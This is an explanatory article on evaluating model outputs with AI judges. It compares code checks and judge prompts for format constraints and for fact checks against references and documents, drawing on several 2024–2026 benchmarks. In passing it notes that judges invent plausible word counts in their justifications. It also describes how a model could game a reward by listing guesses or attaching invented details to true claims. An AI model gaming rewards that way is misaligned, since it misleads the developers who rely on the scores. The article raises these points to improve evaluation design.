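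Checkers written in code have bugs too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports 503 cases in which code blocks inside an answer interfered with checks on the surrounding text. In one example, a model wrote five sentences and a block of code, and the checker counted eight sentences because it also split the code at every full stop. The paper also found 124 cases involving unexpected but equivalent formats. For instance, 23 models marked code by indenting it, while the checker looked for backticks.

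These errors are as consistent as a judge's biases but much easier to fix. A developer can find the faulty line, change it (here, by removing code blocks before counting) and rerun the checker on every stored answer with almost no computation.

### Asking a judge to count words

Shergadwala's experiment shows what can go wrong when a judge checks a whole review with one prompt, without all this programming. It used 80 invented employee profiles, 50 for performance reviews and 30 for career statements. Four models each wrote a text for every profile, and the same four models then judged all 320 texts. Each judge assessed every text 90 times, making 115,200 judgements in total. For each question, the judge wrote a short justification followed by yes or no. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero, which should make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

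The verdicts hardly changed between runs. On the performance reviews, agreement averaged 99.88% for objective questions and 99.98% for subjective ones. The justifications were much less stable. To measure their stability, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each justification, such as the word count it cited, and grouped justifications with matching evidence. The stability score is the share of the 90 runs in the largest group.

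| Question about the review | Runs in the largest group |
|---|---|
| At most 200 words? | 19.4% |
| Constructive tone? | 70.9% |
| Exactly the right keys? | 71.9% |
| Valid JSON? | 87.8% |
| At least two project examples? | 95.9% |

A judge's justifications can vary between runs and still be correct. When checking the keys, a judge might list them in one run and write that all of them are present in the next, and the method counts these as different. The same goes for tone, where several passages may support the same verdict.

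The result for word counts is more serious. A text has only one word count under a given counting rule, so at most about 19% of the runs could have cited the right number. The judges apparently made up a plausible figure each time and then gave the same verdict as before.

Those verdicts may still have been right. If a review has 150 words, a judge that estimates 140 in one run and 165 in the next will correctly pass it both times. Errors are more likely near the limit. Suppose a judge's estimates center on the true count with a standard deviation of 15 words. It would wrongly fail a 150-word review less than once in 2,000 tries, but it would wrongly pass a 210-word review about a quarter of the time. A test set made up mostly of short reviews would reveal few of these errors.

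The experiment measured consistency rather than correctness and had no gold labels. Its judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, all fairly old models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may count better, but there's little reason to take the risk when one line of code gives the exact number. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything a program can verify, including word limits, JSON and exact phrases, and keeping the judge for meaning and style.

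### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

*IF-RewardBench*, unlike Shergadwala's experiment, tests judges against gold labels. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Existing code checkers supplied the gold labels for some constraints. For the rest, two people judged each answer independently, and a third resolved disagreements.

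The team tested judges in two ways. First, the judges gave a yes or no on every constraint. The team then ranked the answers to each instruction by the share of constraints the judge had passed, and compared this ranking with the human one. The human ranking puts one answer above another only if the first meets every constraint the second meets and at least one more, so the team did not have to decide which constraints matter most.

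| Judge | F1 on passes | F1 on violations | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The "people" in the first row had not worked on the gold labels. Gemini-3-Pro, the best AI judge, had a Kendall correlation of 0.609, which means it put about 80% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. People ordered about 88% correctly.

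F1 on passes makes the judges look better than they are. The answers met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that passed everything would get an F1 on passes of roughly 0.85, which is about what several of the open models scored. F1 on violations separates the judges far more clearly, and Wen and colleagues say the main bottleneck is that judges fail to detect violations. In the performance review, a judge with this weakness would accept "several other projects" as a second example.

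Judges did best on numerical and format constraints. They did worst on style and on what the paper calls situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and people was also widest on these two. These results fit the rule of thumb that models suit checks with clear answers.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It lists format structure among the five types of criterion that were hard for most judges, and reports that GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of questions about ordering, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest.

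The difference comes mainly from how Pan and colleagues chose their criteria. They started with 20,685 criteria from existing benchmarks and had four judges assess each answer against its full list. They discarded any criterion on which all four agreed, and the judges then reconsidered the rest one at a time. If the judges now agreed, their verdict became the gold label and the criterion went into an Easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models read their arguments, and the criterion went into a Hard set if both models reached the same verdict. The two sets together contain 3,486 criteria, about 17% of the original number.

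A plain question about whether a draft is valid JSON would rarely survive the first round, because all four judges would get it right. The format questions that remain are the disputed ones. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| Type of constraint | Share disputed | Accuracy if undisputed | Accuracy if disputed | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 10% | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |
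| Tone | 40% | 99% | 76% | 89.8% |

Here the judge is better at checking format overall but worse at it on disputed questions. *IF-RewardBench* would measure something like the last column, and *RubricEval* something like the second-to-last column.

The two benchmarks also define format differently. In *IF-RewardBench*, format mostly means explicit structure, such as JSON or bullet points, while in *RubricEval* it includes whether a text is "formatted as a travelogue video script", which is much more open to interpretation.

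A closer look at the scores makes the conflict smaller still. The table gives each judge's accuracy on *RubricEval*.

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Format structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Quantity limits | 78.6% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Ordering | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
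| Style and tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |

Pan and colleagues call format structure hard because every judge scored lower on it than its own average for form, a group that also includes quantity and ordering. Compared with each judge's average across all types, format structure was only slightly harder for Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and it was easier for o3-mini. Only GPT-4o did poorly on ordering; the other three judges did better on it than on average. gpt-oss and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and this may explain their advantage on ordering and quantity.

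The gold labels in *RubricEval* are also less certain than those in *IF-RewardBench*, because models produced them. People who labelled a sample of 160 items agreed with 85% of the gold labels. The scores on the Hard set favour o3 because it was one of the two models that decided the labels. It came first, with a balanced accuracy of 84.8%.

*RubricEval* may be the better guide to how accurately a judge checks format if a developer already uses code for the simple checks. Code would handle valid JSON, required keys and word limits, leaving the judge only questions such as whether a text has the structure of a video script. A judge is likely to be much less accurate on those questions than on format constraints in general.

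### Getting better verdicts from a judge

For constraints that code doesn't check, giving the judge an explicit list usually works better than asking it which of two answers follows the instruction better. On *IF-RewardBench*, Gemini-3-Flash had a Kendall correlation of 0.572 when it checked a list of constraints and 0.513 when it compared whole answers. For GLM-4.6, a large open model, the figures were 0.422 and 0.270.

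A list also lets the developer settle conflicts between instructions in advance. In some of the test's examples, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) asks for three bullet points and the user then asks for five. The system prompt should take priority, but when judges compared whole answers to prompts from the same source, most preferred the answer that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6 had a Kendall correlation of −0.568, far worse than guessing. If the list contains only "exactly three bullet points", the judge doesn't have to work out which instruction takes priority.

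The developer can then send the whole list in one call or make a separate call for each constraint. Pan and colleagues compared these options on part of *RubricEval*, with and without asking the judge to reason before its verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4.1, all items | GPT-4.1, Hard set | Qwen2.5-32B, all items | Qwen2.5-32B, Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 63.4% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 49.0% |
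| Whole list, reasoning first | 70.4% | 59.0% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| One constraint per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 56.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| One constraint per call, reasoning first | 82.2% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 62.8% |

With reasoning, checking each constraint in a separate call raised GPT-4.1's score by almost 12 points and Qwen's by more than seven. Part of that gain comes from how the benchmark was built. Four judges, including GPT-4.1, produced the Easy set's gold labels by judging one constraint at a time, so testing GPT-4.1 the same way comes close to comparing it with itself. The Hard set avoids that problem, and there separate calls raised GPT-4.1's score by about four points and Qwen's by about five.

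Separate calls don't help every judge. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen and colleagues compared the same two options on four test sets. The gold labels came from people for three sets and from code for the fourth. Each score below is the average of F1 on passes and F1 on violations.

| Judge | One constraint per call | Whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
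| o4-mini | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.857 | 0.855 |

Llama and GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length by default, did better when they checked the constraints in separate calls. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did better with the whole list at once, and for Gemini-3-Pro it made almost no difference. Wen and colleagues suggest that long reasoning lets a model use the list to see how the constraints relate, while other models struggle with the extra complexity.

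Checking five constraints separately also costs more, because it takes five calls instead of one and each call has to repeat the instruction and the answer. For a reasoning model, it makes sense to try the whole list in one call first. For other judges, separate calls are probably worth the money, especially as code will already have shortened the list. The performance review needs only two calls, one for the projects and one for the tone.

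Whichever method the developer uses, each item on the list should contain a single requirement. In one question, Shergadwala asked whether the review's first sentence gave both the employee's name and the review period. The smallest judge's verdicts agreed across only 88.6% of runs on this question, compared with more than 98% on the others.

The evidence for having judges reason before giving a verdict is more consistent. Doing so improved both judges in the *RubricEval* comparison, with either method, by 6.7 to 9.0 points across all items. On *IF-RewardBench*, turning off reasoning mode lowered GLM-4.6's Kendall correlation from 0.422 to 0.284 and that of a smaller model, Qwen-3-32B, from 0.285 to 0.253. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it.

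Different judges' scores were also closer together when the judges used reasoning and checked each constraint in a separate call. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same set of answers from one small model. When the judges received the whole list of constraints at once and didn't use reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point spread still makes results from different judges hard to compare.

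Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *MCJudgeBench* that reasoning raised macro-F1 for every judge they tested with and without it, but made some judges change their verdicts more often between runs.

Developers can reduce that kind of variation with a majority vote, asking the same judge several times and keeping the most common verdict. Wen and colleagues tried this on *IF-RewardBench* with two judges and measured the Kendall correlation each time.

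| Number of votes | GLM-4.6 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.298 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.294 |

GLM-4.6 improved with up to five votes and Qwen-3-32B with up to three. Extra votes beyond that made no real difference. Voting would have changed almost nothing in Shergadwala's experiment, because the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time.

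Voting is also an expensive way to improve a weak judge. GPT-5-mini scored 0.519 on *IF-RewardBench* with a single vote, higher than GLM-4.6 scored with any number of votes. A developer considering five votes per answer should first check whether one call to a stronger judge costs less.

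## Checking facts against a supplied answer or document

A format check needs only the instruction and the answer, but a fact check also needs something to compare the answer with. In the simplest kind, a supplied-evidence check, the developer puts that material in the judge's prompt. The judge may check whether a short answer matches a reference answer, or whether a document supports a claim, meaning a single statement from a longer answer.

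The judge checks whether a reply agrees with the supplied answer or document, which may itself be wrong. If an order record contains the wrong dispatch date, a reply that repeats it will pass.

### Matching a short answer to a reference answer

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel left the warehouse and how much it weighs. The reference answer, from the order record, is "12 March, 2,480 grams". The judge receives the question, the reference and the model's reply, and has four things to do:

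1. Identify what the question asks for, here a date and a weight.
2. Find the parts of the reply that answer it, ignoring any apology or extra detail.
3. Compare each part with the reference by meaning, so that "the twelfth of March" counts as a match.
4. Combine the comparisons into a grade.

The developer has to write the rules for grading an answer against the reference, and published tests use different rules. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. An answer is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference, and "not attempted" if it omits any of the reference answer without contradicting it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) kept these grades for a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions.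 *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) added a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers that lack the required detail. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, uses only 1 or 0, and a single missing or wrong item makes the score 0. Numbers must match exactly unless the reference states a tolerance.

Applied to the parcel, the written rules give these grades:

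| Reply | *SimpleQA Verified* | *AA-Omniscience* | *LongDS-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 2,480 grams | Correct | Correct | 1 |
| 12 March, 2,500 grams | Correct | Partially correct | 0 |
| March, 2,480 grams | Not attempted | Partially correct | 0 |
| 14 March, 2,480 grams | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 |

The rules agree on the right reply and the wrong one but disagree on the two in between. None of the rules is mistaken, because the best rule depends on how the reply will be used. A rounded weight is fine for a curious customer but might not be for a customs form.

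The rounded weight passes in the first column because Haas and colleagues add an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer. Small counts must match exactly, medium-sized measurements get a margin of about 1%, and very large quantities get about 5%. The original SimpleQA prompt required a match to the last significant figure, so an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers was wrong when the reference was 8,282. The new range of 8,199 to 8,365 accepts that answer. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

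Hedged and incomplete answers need rules too. Under the revised prompt, a reply that offers several candidates has to commit to one, so "12 or 13 March" counts as not attempted. Without that rule, a model could raise its score by listing guesses. For incomplete lists, the prompt uses the example of naming Barack Obama's children. "Malia" on its own is incorrect, because it implies that he has only one child. If the model names Malia and admits that it doesn't know the other name, the answer counts as not attempted.

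### How reliable the matching is

On short questions with one answer, AI judges' grades almost always match human grades. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the judge on two. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with manual grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, over GPT-5 and two others. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) later audited 100 grades on the same benchmark and found 97 correct.

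A high agreement rate can still leave many bad rejections. To test the quality of SimpleQA's references, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. The team then examined each one:

| Reason for the rejection | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge rejected a right answer | 15 |
| The question or its reference was faulty | 28 |
| The person gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
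| The person misread the source | 6 |

If all the accepted answers were right, the judge rejected only about 1.6% of right answers. But the person gave so few wrong answers that only 13 of the 56 rejections were the person's mistakes. The same will happen with any model that gets nearly everything right, and a growing share of its recorded errors will be errors in the test.

Haas and colleagues looked for the judge's weak points more directly. They had it grade each answer ten times at a high temperature, then read the answers on which its grades varied most. These included right answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and replies claiming that the information didn't exist. This is an easy way to find gaps in a prompt, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

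Some apparent judge errors come from problems with the reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and an AI judge graded 400 short answers. Overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was at least 0.93 for every pair of graders. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several pages, agreement between the two people fell to 0.85, while agreement between the judge and one of them was 0.97. The paper attributes the disagreements to ambiguous references.

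Longer answers are harder to check. In *LongDS-Bench*, a reply may have to give a ranked list with a score for each item. Three people each regraded 150 replies using the judge's instructions, without seeing its verdicts.

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 207 | 22 |
| Judge: wrong | 9 | 212 |

Agreement was 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.86. Almost one in ten of the judge's acceptances was wrong, compared with one in 25 of its rejections. This leniency is surprising because the judge was prompted to be strict and not to allow rounding. It probably occurs because one wrong figure among many is easy to miss. The judge could extract the figures and code could then compare them, applying the rule exactly.

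Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge to compare answers to legal questions with official answers, and the judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, which was 15% of the correct ones. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official ones. Training with this judge would push a model towards unnecessary detail, while training with the more lenient one would reward some wrong figures.

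### When the judge knows a different answer

A judge's own knowledge can interfere with its scoring when the reference contradicts that knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For each question, they wrote one reply matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever reply matched the reference in its prompt.

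The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges did worst when the reply matched the replacement reference, even though that comparison is often trivial. Their accuracy hardly changed when the replacement happened to be what they already believed, so they were able to make the comparison. Asking for written reasoning, adding examples and giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

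The effect was most extreme for science questions with random replacements. Wrong but plausible replacements had a smaller effect, with GPT-4o scoring 77.1% on the same dataset. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so strong current judges probably have little trouble with such replacements. The problem matters more for the small, cheap judges that developers might use to score millions of training answers, especially if the reference contains a company's own policy or a fact that has changed since the judge was trained.

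It is occasionally better for a judge to ignore the reference. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 verdicts found one error, where the judge had accepted an answer that didn't match the reference but was correct under a more obvious reading of a vague question. References also omit some correct answers, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges that see only the reference give those answers low scores. A developer can avoid some of these rejections by listing every acceptable answer in the reference.

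### Deciding whether a document supports a claim

A document rarely contains the claim in the same words, so the judge has to interpret both. Suppose a delivery company publishes this notice:

> Snow closed the Leeds depot on Monday. Most parcels due on Tuesday will arrive by Thursday.

A model reads the notice and tells a customer, "They will all arrive by Thursday." The judge first uses the conversation to work out that "they" means parcels due on Tuesday. It then finds the relevant sentence in the notice and compares the details. The parcels and the day match, but the notice has "most" where the model wrote "all", so the claim is overstated.

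The claim here fails a useful test from the prompt in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), because it would not still be accurate after the words "according to the citation".

The developer again has to choose the possible verdicts. Thakur and colleagues use full, partial and no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, have one category for supported claims and six for different kinds of failure. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, ask only whether a claim is attributable to the document. By those definitions, claims about the notice would receive these verdicts:

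| Claim | Thakur and colleagues | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow closed the Leeds depot on Monday. | Full | Supported | Attributable |
| All parcels due on Tuesday will arrive by Thursday. | Partial | Overstated | Not attributable |
| Snow closed the Leeds depot for nine hours on Monday. | Partial | Unverifiable | Not attributable |
| A fire closed the Leeds depot on Monday. | Partial | Contradicted | Not attributable |
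| The company will refund delivery charges. | None | Unverifiable | Not attributable |

The three-level scale gives half marks to the claim about the fire because the place and the day are right. This makes the scale a poor basis for a reward, since a model trained on it could earn points by attaching invented details to true statements. The yes/no version avoids this but gives a slight overstatement the same score as an invention.

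### How well judges recognise support

Human annotators don't always agree on whether a citation supports a statement. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time, so an AI judge can't be expected to match one person's labels much more often than that.

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of trained assessors on sentences from 45 question-answering systems. On 6,742 sentences that assessors judged without seeing GPT-4o's label, the two agreed 56% of the time, a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support for 18% of the sentences, while the assessors found none for 35%. On other topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%, perhaps partly because the label influenced them.

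The assessors weren't necessarily right, though. Another person rejudged 537 sampled pairs of sentences and passages, and agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original assessors (kappas of 0.27 and 0.07). Both kappas are low, so this is better evidence against the original human labels than for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o did better at ranking whole systems, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79 between its rankings and those based on human labels.

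Newer judges do better on individual claims, at least with a yes/no verdict. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Two people then labelled separate samples of about 100 claims, half of which Gemini 3 Flash had marked as unsupported.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
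|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Second annotator | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.2 looks either mediocre or excellent depending on which annotator it is compared with. It flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the paper attributes to a stricter standard for overstatement. Grok was too lenient by both annotators' standards. The annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so some of the judges' apparent errors were probably differences of opinion.

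Because of these differences, the headline result varied widely, with between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims judged unsupported, depending on the judge. Most of the failures were unverifiable details and overstatements, the cases on which standards vary. Outright contradictions were less common.

Other results also depend on the threshold for support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations at least partially supported the vast majority of claims for most models, but the share with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. In *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims made in peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims. Counting "partially supported" as a match for either neighbouring label raised this to 97.0%.

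*Peerify* also complicates the rule that factual checks should go to models. With the evidence and written labelling guidelines in place, agreement was nearly the same on objective claims (90.5%) as on subjective ones (90.1%).

### Ambiguous examples and wrong labels

The datasets that developers use to test these judges contain many unclear cases. Seo and colleagues gathered examples from 14 of them, each with a document, a statement and a human label. They first discarded about 42% of the examples because the statements were too vague to verify, such as one that referred to "this" without saying what it was. They also removed statements copied almost directly from the document, which left 1,749 examples after balancing.

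Four models then judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three further judges assessed its reasoning, and the team kept the cases that passed all three assessments. People examined the remaining 344:

| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Wrong human label | 117 | 6.7% |
| Model error | 68 | 3.9% |

The selection favoured well-argued disagreements, so these proportions don't apply to judge errors in general. But the first two figures are minimums, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 examples. The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of the inspected cases.

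Over a third of the ambiguous cases depended on context, as when the document has only part of a name and the statement has the full name. Others depended on loose wording or background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United. About a tenth involved numbers, as when the statement has 1,000 and the document has 1,000.3.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the nine judges. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact checking, fell from second to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second.

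### One label for a whole summary

Labeling a whole summary creates another problem, because the score depends on how the sentence labels are combined. A summary usually counts as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. If the source supports two of the three sentences in a summary, the summary scores 0 under this definition, while the average of its sentence scores is 0.67.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels are closer to the average score or the strict score. Five judges checked individual sentences in four collections of summaries, where people had labelled each summary as a whole. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average score for all five judges. In the other two, they did so for three of the five. In one of the largest gaps, the correlation was 0.26 with the average score and 0.14 with the strict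 score.

Judge errors could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm changes a strict score from 1 to 0. The team therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found the judges accurate enough to rule that explanation out. They also reviewed summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five judges had each flagged a sentence as unsupported. Of the 78 sentences that every judge flagged, 61 were unsupported. The confirmed share ranged from 50% to 89% across the four collections.

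Developers who choose a judge by its agreement with human annotators' labels may pick the wrong one, because a judge that catches a single invented sentence is marked wrong whenever the annotator overlooked it. Sentence-level gold labels avoid this problem.

The strict rule, which fails a summary for any unsupported sentence, also rejects faithful summaries when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences, independently of each other. It will reject 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of faithful three-sentence summaries and 57% of those with eight sentences, so training on its verdicts would favour short summaries. Rewarding the share of supported sentences reduces the effect of a single false alarm, but a summary can then score well despite a serious error if it also contains many harmless facts.

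### Longer sources and more important claims

How much the judge has to read also affects its accuracy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built JSFactCheckBench from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Judges label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The team tested judges with the exact passage that human annotators had used, with a longer extract from the same page, and with short extracts from up to ten pages. The table gives macro-F1.

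| Judge | Exact passage | Longer extract | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

When given the exact passage, the small open model LLM-jp-4 is almost as accurate as the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude. It falls behind when it has to find the passage. GPT-5.1 and Claude lose accuracy on the longer extract but almost none from having to choose among pages. A test that supplies only the exact passage would therefore not show the main advantage of the more expensive judges.

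Every judge was also less accurate on the most important claims, those that answer the question directly. For example, if the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that there is normally a fee is direct, while one about hospital charges is supplementary. With the longer extract, Claude was right on 77.0% of supplementary claims and 67.0% of direct ones, and GPT-5.1 was right on 74.7% and 70.7%. The gap was statistically significant for only three of the six judges, including Claude. Supplementary claims were about two and a half times as common, so an overall average mostly reflects accuracy on the easier claims.

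The open models scored worse as judges when they were also given the original question and whole answer. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported when it was given the exact passage and the date. Adding the question and full answer raised this to 93% and cut its macro-F1 from 0.741 to 0.370, even though it was instructed to use the extra text only to work out what the claim referred to. Claude's score barely changed, and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.776 to 0.714.

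### When this check suits a judge

An AI judge is well suited to checking facts against supplied evidence when a short passage or reference settles the question and the developer has decided in advance how to treat near misses. The judge can't infer those rules. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), most of one judge's "false" verdicts came from small rounding differences that the task allowed.

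Examples in the prompt convey the rules effectively. After *KoSimpleQA* (2025) added examples of wrong replies that might look like refusals to answer, agreement with experts on that distinction rose from 75.3% to 97.6%. Seo and colleagues found that nine worked examples improved 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested as judges.

The claim should make sense on its own, so that a weaker judge doesn't need to see the whole answer. If the fact can change, the prompt should include the date on which it has to be true. Replacing a few references with wrong ones is a useful test of whether a small judge follows them. An expensive judge may be unnecessary when the source is already in the prompt. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no statistically clear difference among eight judges on factual support, although its gold labels came from models, not people.

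Partial matches are best kept as a separate verdict, even if the reward eventually has to be a single number. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) had two judges grade 4,160 short answers, and the judges agreed on 98.2%. Most disagreements involved answers that one judge marked "partial" or "other", which the paper left out of its analysis. A developer can also leave such answers out of training, or send them to people. If a large share of answers falls into this category, the rules need more work before anyone uses the scores.

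## Checking facts when no source is supplied

Most long answers contain facts that no reference answer covers. In an open fact check, the judge must find the evidence or rely on what it learned in training.

A language model checks facts poorly when it relies only on what it learned in training. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether individual facts in model-written biographies were true. ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of the facts written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, when the prompt contained no evidence, while human checkers accepted 42.5%. It accepted 47.6% when the prompt included Wikipedia passages. Fact checks with no supplied source therefore usually start with a search.

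### Scoring a short biography

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist:

> Ruth Calloway was born in Leeds in 1931. She was a brilliant botanist who catalogued the mosses of Shetland and won the Harcourt Medal in 1974. Mosses are plants without flowers.

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. A model splits the text into claims and replaces "she" with the name, so that each claim makes sense on its own.
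2. It drops anything that evidence can't settle, here the word "brilliant".
3. A program sends each claim to a search engine and collects the results, often ten titles with short extracts, called snippets.
4. A judge compares each claim with its search results and marks it supported or unsupported.
5. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
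| Calloway was born in Leeds | A local history page agrees | Supported |
| Calloway was born in 1931 | An obituary says 1933 | Unsupported |
| Calloway was a botanist | The obituary agrees | Supported |
| Calloway catalogued the mosses of Shetland | Nothing, although the claim is true | Unsupported |
| Calloway won the Harcourt Medal in 1974 | A list of winners agrees | Supported |
| Mosses are plants without flowers | An encyclopedia agrees | Supported |

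Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. With S supported claims out of T,

P = S / T = 4/6 = 0.67

A model could get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence, so many scores also include recall up to K facts:

R = min(S / K, 1)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Developers usually set it to the median number of claims in the answers that a group of models gives to similar prompts. If K is 8, the biography's recall is 4/8 = 0.5. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

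F1@K = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.57

This kind of recall counts facts without asking which ones. Four supported claims about moss would earn as much as four about Calloway.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The method took its present form with FActScore in 2023. Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, an assistant with a search engine, for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into short facts, people corrected the list, and other people checked every fact against Wikipedia. Two people checked each fact in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for Perplexity AI's.

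Agreement was this high partly because biographies suit the method, which assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

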